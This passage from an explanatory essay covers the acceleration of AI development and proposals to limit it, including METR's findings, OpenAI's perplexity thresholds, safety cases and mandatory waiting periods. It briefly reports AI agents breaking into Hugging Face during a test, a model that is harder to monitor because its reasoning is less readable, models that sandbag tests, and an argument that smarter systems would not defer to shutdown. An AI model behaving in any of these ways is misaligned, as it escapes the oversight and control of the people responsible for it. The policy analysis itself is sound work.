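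OpenAI declared on the same day that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after its agents' break-ins, and it says the pause hurt it competitively. It also published internal measurements that could help its rivals. But it had released GPT-6 Astra after finding it harder to monitor than the previous model. It also hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, which could speed up the progress it wants to limit.

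Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the statement about the handover, Wang named no decision that Meta would keep from AI. Meta also wants more open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

Amodei was right that the companies behave alike, and this is true of Anthropic too. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given something up for the sake of caution, but each decided how much to give up and can reverse that decision. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

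### How much AI speeds up its own development

Both companies worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. If new models arrived faster than anyone could study them, people could lose control of this process without any model disobeying them.

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test results, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according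 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace. Researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, but METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

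Other figures are larger but are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025, but writing code is only part of research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase would let each researcher get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree.

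METR's own estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't judge the estimate well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

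METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. It still criticised one of them, saying that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, judging that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

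### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's 30 November post *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles for the whole industry. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds.

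AI companies had already applied the second principle in "if-then commitments". For example, a company might commit to protecting a model against theft before continuing if the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2024) defended such commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* as rough first attempts that companies could try out and improve, because mature research might take decades.

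The first principle is more surprising from a company that sells AI, because it would hold back even a system that did exactly what its makers intended. OpenAI's reason is that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The off-switch game suggests the same, since a system in it has little reason to defer to people whose judgment is much worse than its own.

OpenAI would raise the limit on AI capability as people became more confident in safety methods and as "human capabilities grow". It isn't clear which human capabilities count. An official with AI tools can understand a model that she couldn't understand alone. If that understanding counts, better AI tools justify allowing more capable AI, and her understanding depends on whether the tools give her accurate information. If it doesn't count, the limit may be too strict, because people will always use tools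 to examine complicated machines.

Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He hasn't yet said how society would decide. So far, OpenAI has proposed the principles, the measure and the first test.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that did come next. For a text of *N* tokens,

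perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)]

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token and *n* = *N*. If every correct token gets a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing between eight equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of this number for its models. They were predicting OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. Assuming natural logarithms, the scores convert as follows:

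| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Not yet known |

A developer can measure a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, before teaching the model to do particular jobs. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a cap on computing power would miss. The score would presumably be harder to fake for a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them, because it is measured while the model is still a basic predictor.

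But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. In between, developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. If the industry had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, it would have prevented hardly any of this progress. Pachocki lists the same weakness. A company that reached a limit could also keep improving its models by putting its effort into later stages of training.

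Companies would also have trouble comparing their scores. Suppose two models predict a 3,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One splits the file into 1,000 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.80, while the other splits it into 800 longer tokens and gets 1.00. Dividing the loss by the size of the file would fix this, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested something similar. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its own model, which was comparable with OpenAI's scores only because both companies split text the same way and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

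The most serious gap for human control is that two models with the same perplexity can differ in how well people can monitor them. A design that moves more of a model's reasoning out of readable text, as Astra's reportedly does, might hardly change its perplexity. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. Developers would then use perplexity to decide when to stop and check, and other tests to decide whether to continue. That is a reasonable use of perplexity, but OpenAI hasn't said what the other tests are. Pachocki's only example is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning, and he didn't propose a first threshold or a date.

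It would be hard to choose a limit anyway. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. The industry would have to stop before reaching a dangerous score without knowing what that score was. We also can't use the score to measure how far a model exceeds people. OpenAI has published no human score, and one would mean little, since a programmer can understand a colleague's code perfectly and still be bad at guessing the next token.

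### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator who isn't convinced can refuse permission without proving that the system is dangerous.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring something similar by law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that frontier developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Assessing models this early makes sense because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company test.

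Before training a model, a developer can show how it will protect the model from theft, what smaller versions did, and which results would make it stop training partway, but it can't show how the finished model will behave. Permission to train would therefore have to be provisional, with further checks as the model improves.

Someone independent also has to review the developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI's role in AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that such a speed-up was under way.

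Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's and work inside an AI company all the time, as some bank supervisors do at banks. They could see models the public doesn't know about. In September, Amodei asked the industry to accept embedded evaluators, and Altman agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

McCandlish says METR's investigation was separate from that plan, but it shows what to expect. Evaluators with deep access can correct a company's account of itself, but the company can still prevent them from publishing their reasons. Evaluators whom the company can send away have oversight but no control, so the public would be better protected if they could report everything to an agency with the power to stop the work.

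### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to work on the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. According to Freedom Bunker, which mainly reposts other coverage, Anthropic already waits 14 days.

Suppose the first model takes 120 days to build, and each later model, built by the one before it, takes half as long as its predecessor did. Ten generations would arrive within about 240 days, eight of them in the last month. Nine 90-day waits between generations would add 810 days, so the tenth model would arrive after almost three years. With 14-day waits, it would arrive after about one year. Real progress won't follow such a neat pattern, but the faster the models improve each other, the more difference the wait makes.

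The wait gives people time but doesn't ensure that they learn anything, and it doesn't limit how much better each new model may be. Companies could avoid it by training a series of models, none of them "much more capable" than the last. The exemption could also let through gains in capability, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research.

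Pachocki thinks people who focus on full automation overlook a nearer danger. Even if AI contributed only ideas for better pretraining and people still ran everything else, a few very good ideas could cause a sudden jump in capability. He thinks this could conceivably happen as soon as 2027. A rule against AI building its successor alone wouldn't prevent such a jump. Amodei's waiting period might, since it applies even when people are involved, but only if the ideas came from a model still in its waiting period.

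### Who could enforce a limit

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Altman has suggested that perplexity could help the companies set safety standards, as they agreed to do in the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

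Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone. He wants a federal agency to set capability thresholds and block models that exceed them without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but he could veto any bill they pass.

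In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it didn't define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. This was human control over AI, but it was also domination. People in other countries lost access to systems they may have relied on because of a government they can't vote out, which gave no reason they could contest.

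The EU has wider legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But these powers mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU. They may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research, and METR found that models used this way were behind Anthropic's acceleration.

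### Rivals who don't stop

A company or country that slows down alone may let someone less careful take the lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait set an American developer back the full 90 days with each generation of models, a nine-month lead would be gone after three generations. The actual delay should be shorter, since the developer could go on improving its products and safeguards with older models. But several waits would still use up much of the lead if Chinese developers didn't wait too.

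Amodei's answer is to combine the limits with controls on chip exports and talks with China. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties, but gave few specifics. It is easier for inspectors to count missiles than to find out what is being trained in a data centre. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also questions whether rival companies and developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

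Every developer can use this objection to justify carrying on, which is a good reason for common rules. Anthropic says it stays at the front partly so that others will copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that staying at the front also encourages others to match its pace, and he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

### Rules that protect the leading companies

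Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's rules would suit companies with large legal teams and let the present leaders "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti wrote that he thought the company's fears were sincere, though sincere people can still write rules that help their own company.

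The effect depends on the kind of rule. A compliance cost of €20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns €20 billion and 20% for one that earns €100 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so a newcomer would start paying just as it caught up with the leaders. A cap on capability has the opposite effect, because the leaders have to wait at the limit while others approach it. It would protect the leaders only if they were allowed to stay above it or decided when to raise it.

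Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The order from the Commerce Department suggests this is a real problem. An agency that could stop any model for any reason would have great power over everyone who depended on AI models. Requiring it to publish its thresholds, give reasons and answer to a court would reduce that power without removing its ability to stop a dangerous model.

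### The cost of delay, and what people can undo

If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 11,500 more deaths. A delay in training a model would not always delay a treatment by as long, and researchers can keep using existing models. But limits on AI still do harm, and the people harmed may never know it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic limits for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will mostly stay in control. If so, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, and governments should instead make society more resilient. METR's findings don't refute this, because they concern how fast a company improves its models, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses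 and public services take much longer to adopt new inventions. But if adoption takes decades, a 90-day wait would hardly delay the benefits. Their objection is stronger against a long halt, or against rules that leave AI in very few hands.

Advisers to the EU have called for the pace of AI development to match how far people can reverse its effects. This would allow quick trials where mistakes are easy to correct, and it could apply to handing over decisions as well as to building models. A benefits office could let an AI system draft letters this month, because an official can rewrite a bad one. It should wait much longer before letting the system stop people's payments, since a family that loses its home as a result may not get it back. By the same rule, a company should wait longer to offer a model for download than to run it in its own data centre.

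A decision can also become harder to reverse after it is made, as happened in the town office that lost its translators. To follow the advisers' rule, an office would have to keep enough trained staff to work without the system and check regularly whether it still could.
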